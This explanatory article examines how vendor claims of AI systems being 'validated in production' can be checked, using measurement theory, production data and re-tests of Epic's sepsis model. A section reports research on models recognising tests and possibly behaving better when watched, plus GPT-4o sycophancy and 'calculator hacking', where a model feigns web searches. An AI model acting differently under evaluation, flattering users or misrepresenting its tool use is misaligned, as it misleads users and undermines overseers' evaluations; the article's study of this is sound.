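# Claims that an AI system is validated in production: what evidence they need and why they are hard to check

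## What does it mean to say that an AI system is validated?

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that it works as claimed for stated users, conditions and purposes. Companies that develop or sell AI systems (vendors) often describe a product as "validated in production", where "production" means use by real users rather than a test or trial. The phrase usually means that the product did well with the vendor's own customers, by the vendor's own measures. The hospitals, public agencies and employers that use the product (deployers) then have to decide how much to trust the claim.

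Suppose that a vendor sells an assistant that answers customers' written questions for shops and banks, and advertises it as "validated in production, 95% accurate, works across cultures". A buyer could not repeat the measurement from this description, even though the number makes it sound precise.

A vendor might tell a shop that its customer-service AI is "95% accurate" and "works across cultures." "Accurate" could mean that the answer agreed with the shop's help pages, that the customer pressed a thumbs-up button, that nobody asked for a human agent, or that a second AI model marked the answer as correct. These four measures could easily give different percentages for the same month of conversations. The buyer also doesn't know whose conversations were counted, in which languages, or whether anyone outside the company has looked at the data. Vendors revise their models often, so the figure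 may come from a version that is no longer on sale. The vendor also gives no comparison with the shop's human agents, and if they get 97% right, 95% would be worse. "Works across cultures" comes with no number. To support it, the vendor would have to show, among other things, that a given score means the same thing in each country, which researchers call measurement equivalence.

### Validation, verification and monitoring

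The usual definition of validation comes from ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts this definition, under which validation is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements for a "specific intended use or application". A system is therefore validated for a particular use. For example, a bank that tests an AI assistant on its own customers' questions, and finds that it resolves them to the standard the bank needs, has validated the assistant for that job at that bank.

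Verification is the narrower task of checking a product against its specification. If the contract requires the assistant to answer within two seconds and quote only prices on the price list, engineers can verify both without meeting a customer, but an assistant that passes may still be useless. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an international standard on testing AI, distinguishes validation as requiring knowledge of the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation concerned. It adds that a developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. A vendor can therefore hardly validate a product alone for a customer it has never studied.

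In the narrow sense, monitoring means watching a running system for faults and changes, for example with an alarm that goes off when the share of abandoned conversations doubles overnight. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, uses the word for any measurement of a system after it enters service, from checks for security attacks to checks on legal compliance. It includes validation among the purposes of monitoring, which gives some support to the phrase "validated in production". But an alarm that detects a change may not show how good the system was before it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data useful for monitoring do not automatically support a claim that one system is better than another, and proposes an "evaluation contract"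 that states the assumptions linking the data to the claim.

None of this vocabulary is settled, and vendors are not the only ones who use "validated" loosely. Rao and colleagues describe common terminology in the field as nascent. When NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, it was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

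### Internal, external and independent validation

Medical statisticians have argued for years about what "validated" means, because they build so many clinical prediction models (formulas or algorithms that estimate a patient's risk). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) defines internal validation as testing a model on the same data, or the same source of data, used to build it. A vendor that trains its assistant on four-fifths of one shop's old conversations and tests it on the remaining fifth is doing internal validation. External validation uses data from people, places or periods not used in development. The vendor could do this by testing the finished assistant on a second shop's conversations, or on the first shop's conversations from the following year.

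Developers often call a randomly held-back portion of their data "independent". Collins and colleagues reject the label, since both portions come from one source even when no patient appears in both. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which researchers trained a model to detect hip fractures in X-rays and tested it on 5,970 images held back at random. The model had a c-statistic of 0.78. This is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, sex, body mass, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the make of scanner and the priority of the order.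 Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from how the hospital handled its patients, and a random split could not reveal this because the held-back images contained the same pattern.

Models also tend to perform worse on new patients. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median c-statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external validation. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another, which made them harder to rank.

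Time has a similar effect. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study of operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its ability to rank patients by risk, which the c-statistic measures, showed no systematic decline, so monitoring that statistic alone would not have revealed the growing overestimate.

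Van Calster and colleagues conclude from cases like these that one external validation is a snapshot and doesn't justify calling a model "externally valid". Collins and colleagues likewise find it "arguably misleading" to call a model validated just because someone has run a study labeled a validation. Buyers can still use validation evidence to choose a model. Both groups want more of it, and Van Calster and colleagues allow that good recent results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, though they wouldn't guarantee good results at the next one. They also recommend a local study before a model is used in a new place.

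A validation is independent when the vendor does not control the questions, the data, the analysis or the publication. For example, a university team might draw its own sample of conversations, score them by its own rules and publish whatever it finds. External validation need not be independent. A vendor can test its assistant at a new shop, analyse the results honestly, and publish them only if they are flattering. Van Calster and colleagues suspect a similar problem in medicine, where some journals require a paper on a new model to include one external validation. They think this rule may encourage researchers to report a single favourable setting.

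### Validity belongs to a claim

So far, "validated" has described systems, but measurement theorists prefer to apply the word to what people infer from a test. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of AI evaluation on that remark. It acknowledges that not every theorist shares the view, although the main professional bodies for educational and psychological testing endorse it.

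Their opening example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. One person infers that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. Another infers that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Both inferences rely on the same score, but the first needs little more evidence because the skills overlap, while the second needs much more. Similarly, a count of correct refund amounts might fully support the claim that a system "gives British customers the right refund figure" but give almost no support to the claim that it "works across cultures".

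Salaudeen and colleagues recommend starting with the claim. The evaluator first identifies what the claim is about and decides whether that is a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as reasoning, safety or helpfulness, which one can measure only through stand-ins. The evaluator then states the claim in full, and only after that gathers new evidence or examines existing evidence to see whether it supports the claim.

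*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), offers three questions that a non-specialist can ask a company: what exactly is it claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? In the brief's example, a high score on an arithmetic test is decent evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues divide that evidence into five forms of validity. The table shows how each form applies to the invented assistant.

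| Form of validity | What the evaluator asks | Asked of the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Are there fraud reports and angry complaints in the sample, or only questions about opening hours? |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an accepted standard, or predict a later outcome? | Do customers whose answers score well actually receive their refunds? |
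| Construct | Does the score reflect the intended quality and only that? | Does a high rating reflect help, or just good manners? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Would it hold at another shop, or in the week before Christmas? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Do managers who chase the score start closing conversations early? |

Content and external validity matter for every claim. If the vendor measures exactly what it claims, such as the share of refund questions that received the right amount, it mainly needs those two. If it measures thumbs-up ratings but claims fewer repeat calls, it also needs criterion validity, which is evidence that the ratings predict repeat calls. A claim about a construct needs all five kinds of validity. Construct validity takes the most work to establish, because the score has to reflect the construct's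 parts, agree with other measures of the same quality, and differ from measures of other qualities.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to look up. A high score is strong evidence that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects. To claim that the system can answer scientific questions in general, someone would have to show that the score predicts results on other specialised exams. The still broader claim that it can reason in general would require ruling out that the test rewards memorised knowledge.

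A vendor might object that it cannot work in this order because it already has the logs and must use them as they are. Lin and colleagues treat starting from the available data as a recurring mistake. Salaudeen and colleagues are more lenient and let an evaluator start with an imperfect measurement and ask what it can support, provided the evaluator narrows the claim to match. The claim "works across cultures" was not narrowed in this way. The more lenient approach seems right for production data, because it leaves the vendor with something true to say.

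Broad claims usually rest on a chain of inferences. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes how evaluators generalise a score to further cases, treat it as a sign of capability, apply it to another site and then add assumptions about human review. The system, the population, the outcome or the conditions may change at any step. In Reynolds's case from legal research, a benchmark result and a study of the system in use can each be sound and still not combine to support the broader claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) proposes a remedy from educational testing, which is to state the intended inference, list the conditions under which each step would hold, and give evidence for each condition. For the invented vendor, the list would include at least that future customers resemble present ones and that the version on sale is the one that produced the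 figure.

### From an idea to a number

Most claims vendors want to make are about constructs, and much can go wrong in measuring them before anyone collects data. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level scheme from political science, a field that has long measured disputed ideas such as democracy. "Helpful customer support" can serve as the example.

The background concept is everything that people mean by the phrase. Some customers want speed and others want patience. A shop may think it is helpful to suggest a more expensive product, but the customer may disagree. These meanings can also differ between languages and cultures.

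The systematised concept is an explicit definition that selects some of those meanings and ties them to things one can observe. The vendor might define a reply as helpful if it is correct under the shop's policy, it addresses the customer's question, and the customer does not have to write again about the same matter within seven days. The definition also has to specify how these conditions combine, for instance whether a reply that meets two of them earns partial credit.

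The instrument is the set of tools and decisions used to apply the definition: written guidelines for the people who rate the replies, the choice of those raters, a program that searches for repeat messages, and a rule for combining the ratings and search results. Measurements are the output of applying the instrument to actual conversations, for example 430 helpful replies in a sample of 500.

Wallach and colleagues argue for separating these levels so that people can see what they disagree about. In their running example, text that demeans social groups, someone might point out that the definition leaves out common slurs. That is a fault in the concept, and members of those groups are well placed to spot it. An auditor might instead find a bug that drops one item from the total, which is a fault in the instrument that engineers can fix. They argue that AI developers often go straight from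 the background concept to the instrument. A vendor does this when it measures "helpful" by counting thumbs-up clicks. Customers who think helpfulness means something else see a percentage but have no definition to dispute.

The paper anticipates complaints that all this is a rigmarole, and answers that anyone who already thinks about their assumptions will lose little by writing them down and may discover some they had missed. It also warns that an instrument that proved valid in one context may not be in another, so somebody has to re-examine it in each new context. A seven-day rule that suits a shop may be meaningless for a bank whose mortgage customers write once a month.

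### What a checkable claim must state

A team that has defined helpfulness well must still decide whose conversations to count. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) extends the four-level scheme for this reason. It describes every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The amount, instances and population need to be defined as carefully as the concept. For example, a team that wants to know how often a search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use will greatly overestimate the rate if it samples sessions in which testers were trying to provoke stereotypes.

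That form does not by itself require a comparison or a version number, and a buyer needs both. A claim that somebody else could check has to state five things:

- the system version, including any settings or added components that affect its answers;
- the measure, with the definition behind it and the way the vendor scored it;
- the target population, meaning all the people and situations that the claim covers;
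- the baseline, which is whatever the system is up against, such as human staff, a simple rule or last year's version;
- the conditions of use, such as the period, the languages, the kinds of task and the amount of human help.

Rewritten this way, the invented advertisement might read: "Between March and May 2026, version 4.1 of the assistant gave the correct refund amount, under the shop's written policy, in 95% of refund questions from customers in Britain and Ireland who wrote in English. Human agents reached 93% on comparable questions in the same months. Customers could ask for a human at any point." This version no longer mentions cultures, but a second team with access to the conversations could now try to reproduce the 95%, and a bank in Osaka could see that the figure does not cover its customers. The buyer would still have to ask who did the checking, which is a fact about the evidence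 and separate from the content of the claim.

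## What can a company's own production data show?

A vendor that calls its product "validated in production" usually relies on production data, meaning the logs, ratings, outcomes and complaints that a system generates while serving real users. This data can reveal things that laboratory tests miss. But companies collect most of it to run a service, so it may not include what a buyer needs to know.

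### The case for production data

Production data reflect the mix of tasks that users actually bring, while developers' safety tests often depart from that mix on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult conversations that earlier models had handled imperfectly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On an earlier set of this kind, GPT-5 gave unacceptable replies to 24.1% of the prompts about harassment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, puts the rate in ordinary ChatGPT use at 32 per 100,000 replies. Difficult prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but a buyer who wants to know how often customers will get a bad answer needs the production figure.

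Production data are also large enough to reveal rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 1,000 ordinary messages would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one such message, while a million messages would include about 100.

Customers use a whole product, which can fail even when the underlying model has not changed. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. In early March the company lowered the model's default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. Later that month it introduced a bug that made the assistant seem forgetful, because once a session had been idle for over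 an hour, the product discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. In April a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. None of this affected the API, the interface through which developers send requests directly to the model, so a test of the model alone would not have found the problems. Anthropic's staff and its evaluations did not reproduce them at first, and the company credits users' reports with making the fixes possible.

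Real use can also expose a problem quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that turned out to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company watched early use for two days, decided by 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The signs aren't always so clear. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first could hardly distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

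### When a model recognises a test

Another argument for production data is that language models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed transcripts to 12 models and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The models' c-statistics (AUROC) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

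If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the test will overstate how well it treats customers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the environment. Suppose a tester asks a shop's AI assistant to approve an unusually large refund. If the size of the refund makes the model suspicious, the same request from a real customer should make it just as suspicious, so the test is still representative. But if the model notices that the shop's database holds only three invented customers, it has found a clue that would never appear in real use.

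Researchers have not settled how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test when asked. Studies of whether models act on what they notice have reached different conclusions, and many cover a single model or a narrow task. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the UK institute's comparison of two versions of Claude. The newer one identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5%, but it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such mentions in another model's safety tests and real traffic, and also warns that a model's silence does not show it is unaware. Production data therefore have an advantage here, but its size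 is not yet known.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

Production data normally arrive after release, when users have already met the failures. Williams and colleagues studied a way to use such data before release, which they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated search looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. AI graders count how many replies fall into 20 defined categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools, and the rates serve as forecasts. After release, the same graders examine the new model's real conversations to show how accurate the forecasts were.

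The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its production results, although they had improved their method after its release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases that could be compared with the difficult prompts, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). For example, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had correctly predicted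 a fall. Thirteen cases are few, however, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change.

The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In 6 of 9 categories, it did beat estimates based on the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, though both corrections made their own method look worse.

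The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from technical differences between the simulation and the live product. OpenAI can fix such differences, which is encouraging, but anyone who had already relied on the forecast would have underestimated the problem.

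GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations and far below the 98.9% or more for each group of conventional tests. But in that experiment GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the conversations. In an actual forecast, an older model would have written them, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's family remain even after another model rewrites the last nine messages. This problem may be small when both models come from the same company, but it could be larger for a vendor that replays conversations from a rival's product.

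OpenAI still uses the method. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes simulation as a complement to targeted tests, since it cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

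### Why operating data may not answer the question

To get these results from the raw logs, the researchers first had to choose a sample, define each kind of misbehaviour and decide what to compare. A vendor that skips this work may have accurate records that do not support its claim. Lin and colleagues describe five ways operating data and a claim can fail to match. Their examples come from automated driving, but each mismatch can also occur with a chatbot.

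A construct mismatch occurs when a vendor treats something it can easily record as the quality it wants to claim. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test against the old version. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The clicks may have recorded approval accurately, but people sometimes approve of flattery that does them no good. OpenAI had also used such clicks to train the update, which made them a weaker check on the result.

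Exposure means the number of opportunities for an event to happen. If complaints about a chatbot double while conversations triple, the complaint rate has fallen by a third, although the count alone would make the product look worse. The rate also depends on the unit of exposure. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the people active in a given week. A company could truthfully quote either figure, but the one for messages makes the problem look seven times rarer.

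A domain mismatch arises when the claim covers users or conditions that the data leave out. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They say their rates best represent the remaining traffic. An insurer that plans to use ChatGPT Enterprise to read uploaded claim forms would learn little from those rates.

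The fourth mismatch concerns capture, or how events become data. If a shop moves the complaint button from its chat window to a separate help page, it will probably record fewer complaints even though the answers are no better. Classifying the records adds more errors, especially for rare events. Suppose 100 out of a million messages show signs of a crisis, and an automated filter catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms and only 90 real cases. OpenAI says it tolerates some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small differences in measurement can substantially change the numbers it reports.

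Governance concerns who controls the evidence. A chatbot vendor could compare the share of questions resolved this April with the share in its worst month last year, and customers without the full records would not notice that it had chosen the worst month. Lin and colleagues still want vendors to be able to take part in evaluation, because the vendor often has the only complete record of how people used the system. They ask for openness about definitions and methods, along with outside audits and independent replication where possible. Such outside checks are difficult for chatbots because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't access private conversations.

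The evaluation contract Lin and colleagues propose for comparative claims addresses all five mismatches before anyone interprets the data. If the vendor of the invented support assistant wanted to claim that its new version handles refunds better than the old one, the contract might look like this.

| Mismatch | What the contract must specify | Possible entry for the refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability, and an outcome that represents it | The customer receives the amount due under the shop's policy |
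| Exposure | The opportunities over which to count | Every conversation in which a customer asks for a refund, including abandoned ones |
| Domain | The users and conditions that the claim covers | Customers in Britain and Ireland who write in English, from March to May |
| Capture | How records arise, who classifies them and who can see them | Payment records matched to conversations; staff judge unclear cases without knowing which version was involved |
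| Governance | Access to data, choice of comparison, disclosure and independence | Each version serves a random half of customers; an outside auditor can draw a separate sample |

The vendor would have to write most of this before launch, because it cannot later recover abandoned conversations that it never logged. Lin and colleagues present the contract as a concept they have not tested empirically, and they say its usefulness outside automated driving needs further study. A buyer can already use it as a list of questions, but there is no evidence yet that vendors who complete such a contract make more accurate claims.

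### Which claims can the data support?

Some claims about a running service need little evidence beyond its logs, but others need evidence from outside them. The list below runs roughly from the least to the most demanding claim.

1. The service ran. Records of uptime, response times and errors can support this almost by themselves, provided that failed requests also leave a record. A vendor that advertises "ten million conversations handled" may have shown nothing more.

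2. The service met a target on this traffic. The vendor also needs to define the measure and the target in advance, and then count every eligible conversation or a random sample of them. If an AI model does the scoring, people have to check enough of its decisions to know how often it errs. Williams and colleagues' production figures are of this kind, since they give the rate at which graders found defined misbehaviour in one part of ChatGPT's traffic.

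3. The service served these users well. This requires evidence that meeting the target was good for the users, and much of that evidence lies outside the chat: whether the refund arrived, whether the customer had to telephone anyway, and what happened to people who gave up. The vendor should also report groups of users separately, because a good average can hide a group that fared badly. Expert reviewers can help, but they won't always agree. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, OpenAI found that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

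4. The service did better than the alternative. The vendor needs results for the alternative with similar users over the same period, preferably by assigning users at random. Comparing the months before and after an upgrade is much weaker. In the GPT-5 series, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from that model to the next, although Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI was also adjusting the product in those periods. Even a fair comparison says little about whether users were well served, since the alternative may have been poor.

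5. The service will serve other users well. The vendor needs data from those users, or good evidence that they resemble the present ones in the ways that matter. Williams and colleagues also based forecasts on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent production data to 2.44, even though both sets came from users of the same company's chatbot. A new country or language could change the traffic far more, so the vendor should run a trial there before making the claim.

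## What happened when outsiders re-tested vendors' claims?

Researchers have repeatedly re-tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018. The model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals had it.

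Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the range came from Epic's internal documents and from results it had reported with researchers at other health systems.

The AUC (area under the curve) is another name for the c-statistic. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, and it describes ranking across all possible alert thresholds. An AUC of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of alerts are right or that the model catches 80% of cases, because both of those figures depend on which threshold is used.

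### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the university's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

They also counted the stays in which the score reached 6, an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

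| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It was right in 843 of its 6,971 alerts, or 12%. That is better than picking patients at random, which would find sepsis about 7% of the time, but staff would still have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

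Doctors had spotted most of those 843 patients themselves. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, so the hospital would have had to investigate 38 flagged stays for each patient the alert might have helped. Epic cited the same number in the model's defence, saying the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Both descriptions are accurate. Whether 183 patients justify nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much work an alert creates and how much harm a delay does, neither of which the study measured.

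Epic's main objection was that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had not allowed for the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would probably have greatly reduced the false alarms. CAP Today, a pathology magazine, cites an Epic report in which 16% of alerts were right at a threshold of 4% and 50% were right at a threshold of 40%. But raising the threshold can't catch more cases, so the model would still have missed those 1,709 patients and probably others. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, so this objection doesn't explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range.

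### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

The definition of sepsis explains more of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, describes two problems with how Epic developed the model. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Doctors miss some cases and recognise others late, so a model trained on these records learns to predict which cases doctors will recognise and when.

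The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. Singh nonetheless said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. Another group's result fits his view. Those researchers identified sepsis from diagnosis codes in 11,512 hospital stays and obtained an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Their patients were also different, so the definition may not fully explain the higher AUC.

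A second Michigan study, from 2024, isolated the effect of timing. The researchers took the scores that the model had already produced for 77,000 hospitalised adults and asked how often it ranked patients with sepsis above those without. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives three answers:

- 87% when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay;
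- 62% when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis;
- 53% when they used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

The model, hospital and patients were the same each time, so the fall must come from which predictions the researchers included. They suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect what doctors already think. Once a doctor has ordered a blood culture or antibiotics, the record contains a strong hint that the patient may have sepsis, and a model can score well by picking up that hint. A vendor could honestly report the 87%, but a hospital that bought the tool for early warning would care about the second and third figures, and 53% is barely better than chance.

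Patients also differ from hospital to hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison across nine hospitals, where the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer, and more patients with several illnesses at once. The model may have done worse at Michigan's large teaching hospital for this reason. Because its performance varies with the patients, neither 0.63 nor 0.83 is a fixed property of the model.

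### The second version largely met Epic's figure

In 2022 Epic released a redesigned model that a hospital can train on data from its own past patients. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2025 video meeting with two Epic employees as the source for this range. Some of the researchers on this paper had also worked on the critical 2021 study.

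This time the vendor's claim held up. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, from the period just after each switched to the new model. The AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Michigan was just below Epic's range, and Emory and MetroHealth were above it. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUCs dropped slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions.

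The researchers also ran the old version in the background on the same patients. It scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version beat it at every site. The 0.84 score shows that even the old version could reach Epic's original range at a suitable site.

The good result is not a guarantee. All four health systems had trained the model on their own patients, so the test does not show how well the model works without that step. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Staff could also see the alerts during the study, and an alert might have prompted a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues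 think this effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

Most alerts were still false. At thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's setting.

A separate test avoided the problem of visible alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, before deciding whether to use it. They judged the same scores for 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions of sepsis:

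| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research; the definition used to train the model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Here, changing only the definition moved the AUC by 0.09, more than the width of the range Epic had reported for the first version. A vendor that chose among the three definitions after seeing the results could report an AUC of 0.94 without miscalculating anything.

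The mix of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Both figures are correct, but the lower one better describes how the model ranks patients on the wards.

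The result of a re-test can also depend on how researchers count predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They first gave each stay a single score, which was the highest prediction in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if the patient didn't develop sepsis. The AUC was 0.86, which matches Epic's claim. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from about 6 to 24.

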